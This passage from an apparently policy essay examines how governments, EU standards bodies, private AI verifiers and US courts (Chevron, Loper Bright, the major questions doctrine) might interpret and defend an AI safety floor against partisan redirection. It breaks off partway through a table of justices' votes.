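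The American changes were only partly a retreat from politics, because they removed work related to proposal (a) but added "ideological bias", which is proposal (b). In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. Both US parties probably welcomed that finding. But CAISI could use the same method to measure whether a model repeats Democratic or Republican narratives.

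### Redirection and politicisation

Elected governments have a good answer to many of these complaints. Voters choose them partly to change what agencies do, and experts have no special authority over which harms count or how much risk is acceptable. Kennedy's department also made a reasonable argument about ACIP. An administration that fills most of a committee in its last year keeps control of the advice after losing the election if its successor cannot replace anyone. Regan could have made the same argument when he dismissed Trump's appointees from the EPA's committees.

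Officials also appear to work less well under a government they disagree with. The economists Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu (2023) matched the personnel records of US federal officials from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees changed with the president but career civil servants did not, and about half of the civil servants were Democrats throughout. The economists then compared the same procurement officers before and after a change of president. When an officer's party was out of power, cost overruns on their contracts were about 8% higher than the average overrun. If a typical contract ran 10% over budget, these would run 10.8% over. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu attribute this mainly to lower morale.

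Because the study followed the same people over time, the result does not simply reflect Democrats and Republicans choosing different jobs. But it concerns costs, and is weak evidence on whether a scientist who dislikes the president reads a test differently. The effect is also small, and a government that replaced experienced evaluators to avoid it might easily lose more in skill than it gained in enthusiasm. For an AI agency, the figures on party membership may matter more, because they bear on the risk of an unintentional science charade.

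Heather Douglas's rule about values suggests a way to tell redirection from politicisation. A government redirects an agency when it openly changes the agency's goals, priorities or tolerance for risk, and politicises it when it interferes with the answer to a factual question. A practical test is whether the experts could still reach and publish a finding that embarrassed the government without losing their jobs.

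| Action | What the government changed | Could an unwelcome finding still emerge? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADVANCE Act, 2024 | The weight the NRC gives to the benefits of nuclear power | Yes | Redirection |
| Order and dismissal at the NRC, 2025 | Speed and tolerance of risk, but also the presumed answer on low doses | Less likely, because commissioners fear dismissal | Some of each |
| Replacement of ACIP, 2025 | Who reviews the evidence | Less likely, with few vaccine specialists on the committee | Mostly politicisation |
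| Repeal of the endangerment finding, 2026 | The EPA's reading of its legal powers | Yes, but it would no longer lead to limits on vehicles | Mostly redirection, if the courts accept the reading |
| Renaming of the UK institute, 2025 | Which risks it studies | Yes, on the risks it still studies | Redirection |

The test's weakness is that a minister can appoint people who sincerely hold unusual views and then leave them alone, and they will publish whatever they find. Murphy's approach helps because he asked whether the members had experience relevant to the committee's task and whether Kennedy had followed a proper selection process. A judge can answer both questions without deciding who is right about vaccines.

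Passing the test is also not enough for a safety floor. The repeal of the endangerment finding shows that a government can remove a protection without disputing the facts it depended on. For most policies that is ordinary democracy, and the next government can reverse it. But a government that wants to remove harms from a safety floor's list should have to amend the text, though it can still redirect the agency's other work.

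## Standards bodies and private verifiers

Private organisations may seem safer interpreters of a floor than any government office, because no president or minister can dismiss their staff. Private committees already write much of the detail of the EU's AI Act. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would license private verifiers to judge the largest developers.

### How a technical standard acquires legal force

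The AI Act imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For example, these systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act does not define the term. Since 1985 the EU has written many of its product-safety laws this way, putting essential requirements in the legislation and leaving the technical details to standards.

The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

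1. The Commission asks a recognised standards organisation to write a "harmonised standard", which is a European standard that supports a particular EU law. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, first in 2023 and again in 2025.
2. A joint committee of the two associations, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Commission officials attend as observers without a vote.
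3. Anyone with an interest can comment on a draft during a public enquiry, and the national bodies normally then vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it legal effect.

Once the reference appears, a company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must assume it complies with the requirements the standard covers. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but few will want to take on that burden, so the voluntary standard is close to a rule in practice.

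The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" with the same legal effect if there is no adequate standard. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered unsatisfactory standards.

Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements, which is hard to do. The Commission rejected an existing international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, partly because it used "risk" in a different sense from the Act. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act focuses on harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could therefore follow the ISO standard and mainly protect itself. The Commission caught the difference, which suggests that its review is more than a formality.

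### Late standards and postponed duties

CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to deliver the standards, and later until August 2026, when most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The newsletter adamleonsmith explains that the EU had asked for standards in areas with no established practice to write down, and that the committee had to reach consensus despite being unusually large and diverse.

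In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a fast track for standards. If the public enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, they can skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They called this exceptional and temporary, but a flaw that a consumer group spots during the enquiry may not be fixed until after the flawed version has taken legal effect.

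EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite. The standard covers how a company organises its procedures, probably one of the less contested subjects.

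By October the EU had already postponed the duties. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2028. In the preamble to the amending regulation, the EU cited delays in preparing standards. These delays were not the only cause, since companies had also lobbied for a postponement.

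The Commission first proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support, which would have let a private committee's pace help determine when the law applied. The fixed dates are better, but the episode still shows that slow technical work can weaken a law even if no one on the committee opposes it. A safety floor should therefore apply from a set date, whether or not the standards are ready.

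### Meroni, James Elliott and Public.Resource.Org

The EU's main ruling on delegation, *Meroni* (1958), concerned a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies run it. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill and won. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court can check their use against objective criteria, but not wide discretion, because an outside body's choices would then replace those of the institution that the treaty made responsible.

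If a court applied this reasoning to a safety floor, a standards body could probably specify how to test whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, but it would have a much weaker legal case for deciding how much help is too much.

Defenders of harmonised standards reply that the Commission does not delegate any discretion, since companies can ignore the standards and the Commission decides whether to publish the references. This reply depends on the Commission actually controlling the outcome, and its control also mattered in *James Elliott* (2016). An Irish builder had used crushed stone containing pyrite in a Dublin youth centre, and the building cracked when the stone swelled. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard for such stone, given that a private body had written it. The Court of Justice said it could, so judges make the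 final decision on what a harmonised standard means. It reasoned that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, partly because the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on the release of nickel from coated items. The Commission refused, citing the copyright of the standards bodies, which sell the standards. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to read the law.

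After these rulings, the Commission accepts that it must monitor the drafting in detail, but says it has no power to interfere with the technical content. The arrangement is lawful only if the Commission has enough control over the drafting, yet it claims too little control to be responsible for the results. The Commission also argues that *Public.Resource.Org* does not require it to disclose drafts, minutes and agendas, because they are not law.

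The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied in April 2026 that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). In November, she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

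### Standards committees and questions of rights

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would do much of the real rule-making under the Act. The European Parliament has no binding veto over harmonised standards, and civil-society groups often lack the money and expertise to take part in setting them.

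For example, a standard on bias in hiring software might tell companies to check that the software wrongly rejects the same share of good applicants among men and women, or that a given score predicts the same chance of success on the job for both. If men and women have different success rates in the data, imperfect software generally cannot pass both checks. A committee that prescribes either one takes a side in a dispute about what fair treatment means, even though its choice looks like a testing protocol. Wagner's "science charade" describes the same problem in public agencies.

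In January the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that fundamental rights were a new challenge for product-safety standards. It said its request to CEN and CENELEC stressed inclusiveness. It added that many more organisations with rights expertise, including the children's charity 5Rights and the equality network Equinet, were taking part than in other product-safety work. The Parliament and member states can formally object to a published standard, but the Commission then decides what to do.

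Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint prompted the Ombudsman's inquiry, says a few large companies dominate JTC 21. The European Commission cites a questionnaire in which civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It also thinks industry should reasonably have a central role, since companies have the technical knowledge and will use the standards.

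Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because the Commission has no official figures, the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who the others work for. Some of the "independents" may be consultants with clients in the industry. The objection about secrecy is therefore stronger than the one about dominance, which nobody can check until the experts disclose their affiliations.

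The EU does pay for some public representation. It gives the consumer group ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, but this money covers work on standards of every kind, and a large AI company could easily outspend both groups.

### The EU code of practice

For general-purpose models, the EU relied on appointed experts. The AI Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". It left much of the detail to a code of practice. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

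The AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to draft the code. Almost 1,000 participants from companies, governments, universities and civil society could comment. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission received the final text on 10 July 2025.

The final text requires companies that sign the safety chapter to assess four risks:

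- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- help with cyberattacks;
- "harmful manipulation", in which a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they judge for themselves whether their models pose any. The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the main risks, but by the third draft the experts had moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider.

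Critics accused the experts who drafted the code both of weakening the Act and of expanding it. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote in protest that it was undemocratic to narrow a law through a code after legislators had agreed on the text. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process because it thought the draft neglected threats to reliable information. Meta refused to sign the final code, arguing that it went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter.

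The experts answered a question of scope that politicians had left open. Three of their four risks closely match the FRONTIER Act's routes to catastrophe, which suggests that quite different political systems can agree on the core of a safety floor. The fourth, harmful manipulation, is closer to proposal (a), on election misinformation, because the code mentions damage to democratic processes. An evaluator can measure how often a model changes people's minds without deciding which opinions are true, but someone must then decide when persuasion becomes manipulation, and the parties may disagree.

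The Act's definition is broad enough to cover manipulation, and both the Commission and the member states' representatives found the code adequate, so the expansion was not partisan. Accountability is the harder problem, because a voter who wanted discrimination back on the main list could not vote out the 13 experts, and the politicians who could have put it there had left the choice to the experts.

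The code also needed interpretation. In October 2026, 15 months after the code's final text, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to read a single commitment about who within a company is responsible for managing risk. The report examines the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose, much as a court would.

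### Regulatory markets and licensed verifiers

Standards bodies write general specifications, while private verifiers judge particular companies. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark have proposed "regulatory markets" for this work. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would license private regulators that could show they achieve those outcomes, and every company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and would lose their licences if they missed the targets.

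This division of labour is attractive because elected politicians would still decide the scope and threshold. It works best if the government can measure the outcome. AI catastrophes, unlike car accidents, are too rare for that, so a government might license a careless regulator for years without noticing.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which an authorised private body would check that developers meet a heightened standard of care. In return, participating developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The government would authorise several bodies so that different approaches could compete, with safeguards to keep them from competing by lowering their standards.

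Ball's scheme is mainly meant for physical harm and loss of property, but it could include algorithmic bias if policymakers and the public wanted that. Developers would then also need protection from civil-rights claims. This would discourage casual expansion of the scheme, because people who wanted it to cover a new harm would have to give up some lawsuits over that harm.

The FRONTIER Act requires the biggest developers to use independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under the July U.S. House text, an organisation applying for an IVO licence must submit a plan setting out its tests, its staff's qualifications, its procedure for correcting deficiencies and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must find that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

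A licensed IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer's mitigation of catastrophic risk is acceptable. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the official version after seeing it. The developer would have 14 days to say how it will carry out any corrections, and the IVO would have seven more days to judge whether they are enough. If new evidence overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report it within seven days. The public would see redacted copies of the regular reports.

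The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the IVO's plan is misleading, its methods become obsolete or it seriously departs from its plan. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if a model the IVO verified turns out to lack acceptable mitigation. But the IVO can keep its licence if it found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to apply.

The bill protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models they assess. Victims can sue only for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a verified model carried out a cyberattack that cost $5 billion but injured nobody, the victims could not sue the IVO even if it had lied. There is a good argument for capping damages, since without immunity a single catastrophe could bankrupt any verifier and few firms would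 enter the market, but this is a weak argument for protecting deliberate misconduct.

### The precedent of the credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies are private bodies that are chosen and paid by the companies they judge. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's estimate how likely a bond is to default, and from the 1970s bond issuers paid for most ratings. American regulators also used ratings from officially recognised agencies to decide what banks and other institutions could safely hold. This gave a private opinion legal force, somewhat like a harmonised standard.

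The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In 2006 Moody's awarded about 30 of these ratings every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of that year's triple-A mortgage securities. Its revenue from rating such complex products rose from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006. An issuer who disliked one agency's likely rating could go to another.

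Some of the ratings were honest errors. The agencies' models underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, and many investors who earned no rating fees made the same mistake. But the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found a more general problem in corporate bonds. As a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, its two larger rivals' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well. Under proposals that rely on competition, verifiers may likewise compete to be lenient instead of accurate.

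| Feature | Rating agencies before 2008 | IVOs under the July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The bond's issuer | The developer |
| Protection from lawsuits | Mainly a free-speech defence | Immunity by statute |
| Government supervision | Very little until 2007 | Licensing, compulsory revocation and repeat assessments on request |
| How soon mistakes appear | Within a few years, as borrowers default | Perhaps only after a catastrophe |

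IVOs would be supervised much more closely, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on their independence. The bill also bars developers from tying their annual compliance auditors' pay to the results, and prohibits financial interests between them. But it has no such explicit rules for IVOs and leaves the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest regulations. It also does not stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one.

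An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers made all these changes together, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

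### Control through the licence

Taking the choice of verifier away from developers could give the government more control. Under the July text the Under Secretary already grants and revokes every licence, and the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary. A president cannot dismiss an IVO's staff but can appoint officials who decide whether the IVO keeps its licence.

This has happened in American higher education. Private accreditors judge whether a university is good enough for its students to receive federal aid, and the Department of Education decides which accreditors to recognize. Some accreditors had required commitments to diversity. Many conservatives saw the American Bar Association's requirement for law schools as a political value disguised as a quality standard.

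In April 2025 Trump ordered the Education Department to act against accreditors whose diversity rules led to unlawful discrimination, if necessary by ending their recognition. In June the department told Columbia University's accreditor that Columbia had broken anti-discrimination law and no longer appeared to meet the accreditor's standards. The accreditor gave Columbia a formal warning later that month. Being private had not stopped accreditors from adopting contested values, or stopped the government from using an accreditor against a university it was fighting.

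The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs a narrower job than accreditors have, and an Under Secretary who wanted them to measure political bias would have to stretch the definition of catastrophic risk. The official could more easily weaken verification by licensing several lenient IVOs and letting developers switch to them, without having to revoke a strict IVO's licence.

Congress could not solve this by making IVOs fully independent of the government, because American courts also limit how much government power private bodies can exercise. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy because a federal agency kept final authority. An IVO that could make binding safety determinations on its own would be vulnerable to legal challenge, much as it would be under *Meroni*. Private verifiers can therefore supply evidence that a government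 did not produce, but the law will usually require officials to be responsible for the decision.

A lottery would make that evidence more trustworthy. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a random draw could assign each of them a licensed IVO for a fixed term. Neither the developer nor the Under Secretary would choose who examines a particular model. The Under Secretary would still decide which IVOs enter the draw, so Congress would need to make it hard to fill the pool with friends of the industry or the president.

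## How far courts should defer to an agency's reading of "safety"

An American official who makes a safety determination can expect a lawsuit, because developers have billions of dollars at stake. A judge then has to decide how much weight, or deference, to give the official's view of what the law means and how dangerous the model is. If the judge doesn't defer on the meaning of "safety", the power to interpret it moves from the agency to the court.

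### From Skidmore to Loper Bright

In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), workers sought pay for time spent on call. The Supreme Court treated the responsible official's view of the law as guidance that could persuade judges but did not bind them. Its weight depended on how thoroughly the official had considered the question, how good the reasoning was, and whether the official had been consistent.

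*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) gave agencies much more power. The Clean Air Act restricted changes to a "stationary source" of pollution. Ronald Reagan's EPA, run by Anne Gorsuch, decided that a whole factory could count as one source, which let companies alter single pieces of equipment more easily. The Court upheld this reading and set out two steps:

1. If Congress directly addressed the question, the judge applies Congress's answer.
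2. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, the judge accepts any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judge would have read it differently.

*What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock, 2024) describes a dispute over the phrase "small electric motors". Congress let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for these motors, and manufacturers argued that motors of between one and three horsepower were too powerful to be small. A court found the phrase ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. Without *Chevron*, the judges would have had to decide for themselves which motors counted as small.

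In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the National Marine Fisheries Service wanted Atlantic herring boats to pay up to $710 a day for the observers who monitor them. The statute expressly made some other fleets pay but did not mention herring boats. Two appeals courts accepted the agency's reading. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) then overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three.

Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which tells courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". He argued that many ambiguities are accidents of drafting, so they don't show that Congress wanted an agency to resolve them. In his view, every statute has a best reading, which judges must find for themselves, and any other reading "is not permissible". Judges may still give an agency's view the weight it deserves under *Skidmore*, especially if the agency adopted it soon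 after the law passed and has kept to it since.

### Facts, policy and the frontiers of science

*Loper Bright* did not change how judges review an agency's factual findings and policy choices. They still set aside a policy choice if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for instance because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that don't fit the evidence.

*Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, decided in June 1983, shows how lenient judicial review of an agency's safety judgments can be. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would do no significant harm to the environment, although nobody had yet built a permanent store. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption, reasoning that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within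 its expertise at the frontiers of science. This gave the agency the most freedom where it had the least evidence. Alvin Weinberg, who would probably have called the question trans-scientific, thought experts' opinions deserved less weight on such questions.

The other ruling, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, stopped an attempt to weaken a safety rule. The Reagan administration had scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, arguing that manufacturers would mostly fit belts that people could detach. The justices unanimously found this arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. But such a ruling only requires a better explanation, and an agency that provides one can reach the same result.

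How much courts defer to an agency on a safety floor depends on which part of the agency's determination the parties dispute. Scope is a question of law, so judges decide it. Courts defer to the agency on the facts, and also on the threshold if Congress left that to the agency, as the benzene case illustrates.

Applying a statutory term to particular facts is harder to classify as a question of law or fact. In 1944 the Supreme Court accepted a labour board's finding that newsboys were "employees", and in *Loper Bright* the Court treated that ruling as a narrow exception for decisions that depend closely on the facts. If overdoses in thirty hospitals on one night led to a lawsuit over whether they were a "single incident", the agency would therefore argue that the question was factual, and the developer would argue that it was legal. *The Supreme Court's New New Deal* (2024), from the Competitive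 Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, accepts that a rule should normally survive if the dispute is only about facts and the agency has substantial evidence.

### Election misinformation under each approach

If an agency adopted proposal (a), on election misinformation, in a formal rule, the outcome in court would depend on the judge's approach, but even more on the statute's text.

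| Approach | House bill's list of routes to catastrophe | Warner's "public health or safety" |
|---|---|---|
| *Chevron* | Rejected, because Congress listed the routes and this is not among them | Probably upheld, because riots do endanger the public |
| *Skidmore* | Rejected | Probably rejected, because the reading is new and would be hard to defend as consistent |
| *Loper Bright* | Rejected | Depends on what the judge considers the best reading |
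| *Loper Bright*, if Congress told the agency to define the term | Rejected if the definition goes beyond the list | Probably upheld |

If the judge held that the statute allowed the rule, the court would then review the agency's forecast that false reports could leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The agency would cite *Baltimore Gas* to argue for deference, but that ruling concerned a nuclear regulator predicting the behaviour of nuclear waste, and engineers who test AI models have no special expertise in predicting riots. Whatever the statute meant, the developer could also challenge the rule as a violation of free speech.

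Deference barely matters when the floor is a precise list, but it matters a great deal when the floor is a phrase such as "public safety". *Chevron* would let an agency choose among the phrase's many reasonable meanings, and would let the next administration choose a different one.

### Net neutrality

The two-decade fight over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, shows how this works. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can impose strict rules on a "telecommunications service" but not on an "information service". Congress defined both terms in 1996, but the definitions do not make clear which one covers broadband.

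| FCC decision | President | Broadband is | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | George W. Bush (Republican) | An information service | Upheld in 2005 under *Chevron* |
| 2015 | Barack Obama (Democrat) | A telecommunications service | Upheld in 2016 under *Chevron* |
| 2017 | Donald Trump (Republican) | An information service | Upheld in 2019 under *Chevron* |
| 2024 | Joe Biden (Democrat) | A telecommunications service | Rejected in January 2025 under *Loper Bright* |

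Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* that the FCC relied on *Chevron* both to impose net neutrality and to undo it. Each time, the FCC changed its reading under a president of a different party, while the statutory definitions stayed the same.

The 2005 ruling in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X* went further. An appeals court had held that cable broadband was partly a telecommunications service. The Supreme Court ruled that the FCC could still adopt the opposite reading, because a court's earlier interpretation bound an agency only if the court had found the statute unambiguous. Clarence Thomas, who wrote the opinion, said in 2020 that he had changed his mind, and Roberts criticized the rule in *Loper Bright*.

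Under *Brand X*, an agency could read a safety floor to cover political bias during one presidency and exclude it during the next, even after a court had ruled on the point. Defenders of *Chevron* would reply that this is democratic, since voters choose presidents but not judges. That is a good argument for broadband policy, but a much weaker one for a floor meant to stay the same when the government changes.

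Independent judgement by courts stops the reversals, but the judges who hear the case then choose the reading that lasts. Opponents of the 2024 decision sued in several appeals courts, and a lottery sent the cases to the Sixth Circuit in Ohio. The previous two rulings had come from a different court, in Washington. Three judges, all appointed by Republican presidents, decided that the best reading was the one Republican commissioners had favoured. That reading may well be the best one, so the decision doesn't show bias. But if the lottery had sent the cases to other judges, they might have made the opposite reading permanent.

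Roberts answers that Congress can revise a statute if judges get it wrong. This works for the FRONTIER Act, which would be ordinary law, though Congress has never settled the broadband question. If the safety floor were entrenched, correcting a judge's mistake could take a constitutional amendment.

Courts are also better placed to stop officials from expanding a safety floor for partisan reasons than from weakening it. A developer whose model the government blocks can sue right away. If an official lets a dangerous model through, the people at risk may not know, and they would struggle to show the concrete injury that American courts require. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), judges have also generally refused to review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. But *Loper Bright* helps when officials weaken a floor openly, through a new legal reading. For example, judges owe no deference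 to the EPA's claim that the Clean Air Act gives it no power over vehicles' greenhouse gases.

### What studies of judges have found

If judges vote for their own party's policies, independent judgement will replace presidents' politics with judges' politics. In 2006, Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein studied Supreme Court and appeals court rulings that applied *Chevron* and found that judges' politics still influenced their votes. In the appeals courts, Democratic appointees were more willing to uphold agencies' liberal readings, and Republican appointees were more willing to uphold conservative ones.

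Miles and Sunstein's study showed that *Chevron* did not eliminate partisan judging, but it lacked a comparison with cases where judges owed no deference. Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker made that comparison for the appeals courts in 2017 and found that agencies won considerably more often when judges applied *Chevron* than when they used *Skidmore* or decided for themselves. With Christina Boyd, they reported in 2018 that *Chevron* also made judges' politics matter less, though some partisan difference remained.

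These findings support deference, but judges had some choice about whether *Chevron* applied, and they may have used it mostly when they were already inclined to agree with the agency. Some of the difference in win rates could therefore come from the cases rather than the doctrine. The studies also measured whether judges agreed with each other, not whether their rulings stayed consistent over time, which a safety floor requires. For example, a Democratic and a Republican judge who both deferred to the FCC would have agreed with each other in 2016 and again in 2019, but they would have upheld opposite rules in those two years.

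The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) expected the end of *Chevron* deference to matter most in the lower courts, because the Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016. It said agencies might lose more often in the lower courts, but judges could limit those losses by giving more weight to agencies' views under *Skidmore* or by finding that Congress had delegated the decision to the agency.

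The FCC's record since then fits this mixed forecast, though two cases are too few to estimate a win rate. The agency lost on broadband, but in September 2025 another appeals court upheld nearly $47 million in penalties against Verizon for breaching confidentiality rules. According to Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2025), an advocacy group that opposed *Chevron*, the judges found that the statute gave the FCC some discretion. Judges also have plenty of room to differ, because *Loper Bright* left open how they should exercise their independent judgement, as *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) notes. *Chevron's Legacy* (2025) predicts that they will disagree about which reading is best.

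### The major questions doctrine

Judges are sometimes suspicious of an agency's reading. Under the major questions doctrine, they hesitate to read vague words as granting a power of vast economic and political significance, and ask the agency to show that Congress clearly authorised it. The Supreme Court first named the doctrine in a majority opinion in 2022, but two pandemic cases better show how it would apply to a safety floor.

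The CDC banned evictions in most of the country because people who lost their homes might spread Covid by moving in with others. It relied on a 1944 law that allows measures "necessary" to stop the spread of disease and mentions fumigation and pest extermination as examples. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court blocked the ban by six votes to three. The majority said the CDC's reading would also have let it order free grocery deliveries to the sick. The dissenters thought the law's words were broad enough to cover the ban.

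The CDC first imposed an eviction ban under Trump, so the ban was not clearly a partisan expansion of the agency's authority. It was still a big stretch, because almost anything that makes people meet can lead to an infection, just as an eviction can.

The other case was *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022). OSHA, which is responsible for "safe and healthful working conditions", required large employers to make their staff get vaccinated or take weekly tests. The rule covered 84 million people. The justices blocked it by the same margin, reasoning that OSHA may regulate the dangers of work but not the general risk of catching Covid, which people face everywhere.

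On the same day, in *Biden v. Missouri*, the justices voted five to four to let the government require vaccination for staff at hospitals and other facilities that receive federal health money. The statute behind that requirement also referred to health and safety. But hospital regulation ordinarily includes protecting patients from infection, whereas workplace regulation does not ordinarily include vaccinating most of the workforce. Proposal (a) resembles the OSHA rule because it starts from a real danger but would have an AI regulator supervise political speech.

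Exactly when the doctrine applies is still in dispute. In Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, the lawyer Max Sarinsky reads the recent opinions as requiring that the power be new, transform the agency's role, and have great economic and political significance. Neil Gorsuch argued in 2022 that political significance or billions of dollars in private costs could be enough.

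Delaying a single frontier model could cost its developer billions, so under Gorsuch's test the doctrine might apply to nearly everything an AI regulator did, including a sensible rule about the faulty hospital model in proposal (c). Sarinsky's test would leave the regulator freer, but "new" is a poor guide for an agency that has just opened, because it will be using all its powers for the first time.

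In February 2026 three Supreme Court justices used the major questions doctrine against a Republican president's policy. Trump had imposed tariffs under an emergency law that lets the president "regulate" imports. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices ruled the tariffs unlawful, but only Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the doctrine. Elena Kagan and the two other Democratic appointees reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. The law professor Ronald Levin concludes in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that the doctrine may matter less than people thought, since nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he would have decided differently without it.

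In the latest ruling, *Mullin v. Friends of the Ruidosa Church* (2026), issued on 9 November, the U.S. Supreme Court treated the major questions doctrine as a rule for interpreting statutes and said there was "no such thing" as a constitutional major questions claim. A river guide and two nonprofits had sued to stop border barriers in the Big Bend region of Texas, where the Secretary of Homeland Security had waived environmental laws. The statute allows only constitutional challenges to such waivers, so they presented their major questions argument as a constitutional claim. A district judge agreed, but the Supreme Court put that decision on hold.

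The order is temporary, but its reasoning shows a risk in drafting safety floors. If Congress allowed only constitutional challenges to safety determinations, perhaps to speed up urgent cases, a developer could no longer argue in court that the agency had stretched the word "safety", and it would be much easier to expand the word's meaning for partisan ends.

### Whether the doctrine is itself partisan

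Critics say that conservative justices invented a demanding test for Democratic policies. The votes in six recent cases partly support this, but they also raise a suspicion of partisanship about the liberal justices.

| Policy and year of ruling | Gorsuch and Barrett | Roberts | Kavanaugh | Thomas and Alito | Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction ban, 2021 | Against | Against | Against | Against | For |
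| Vaccine-or-test rule, 2022 | Against | Against | Against | Against | For |
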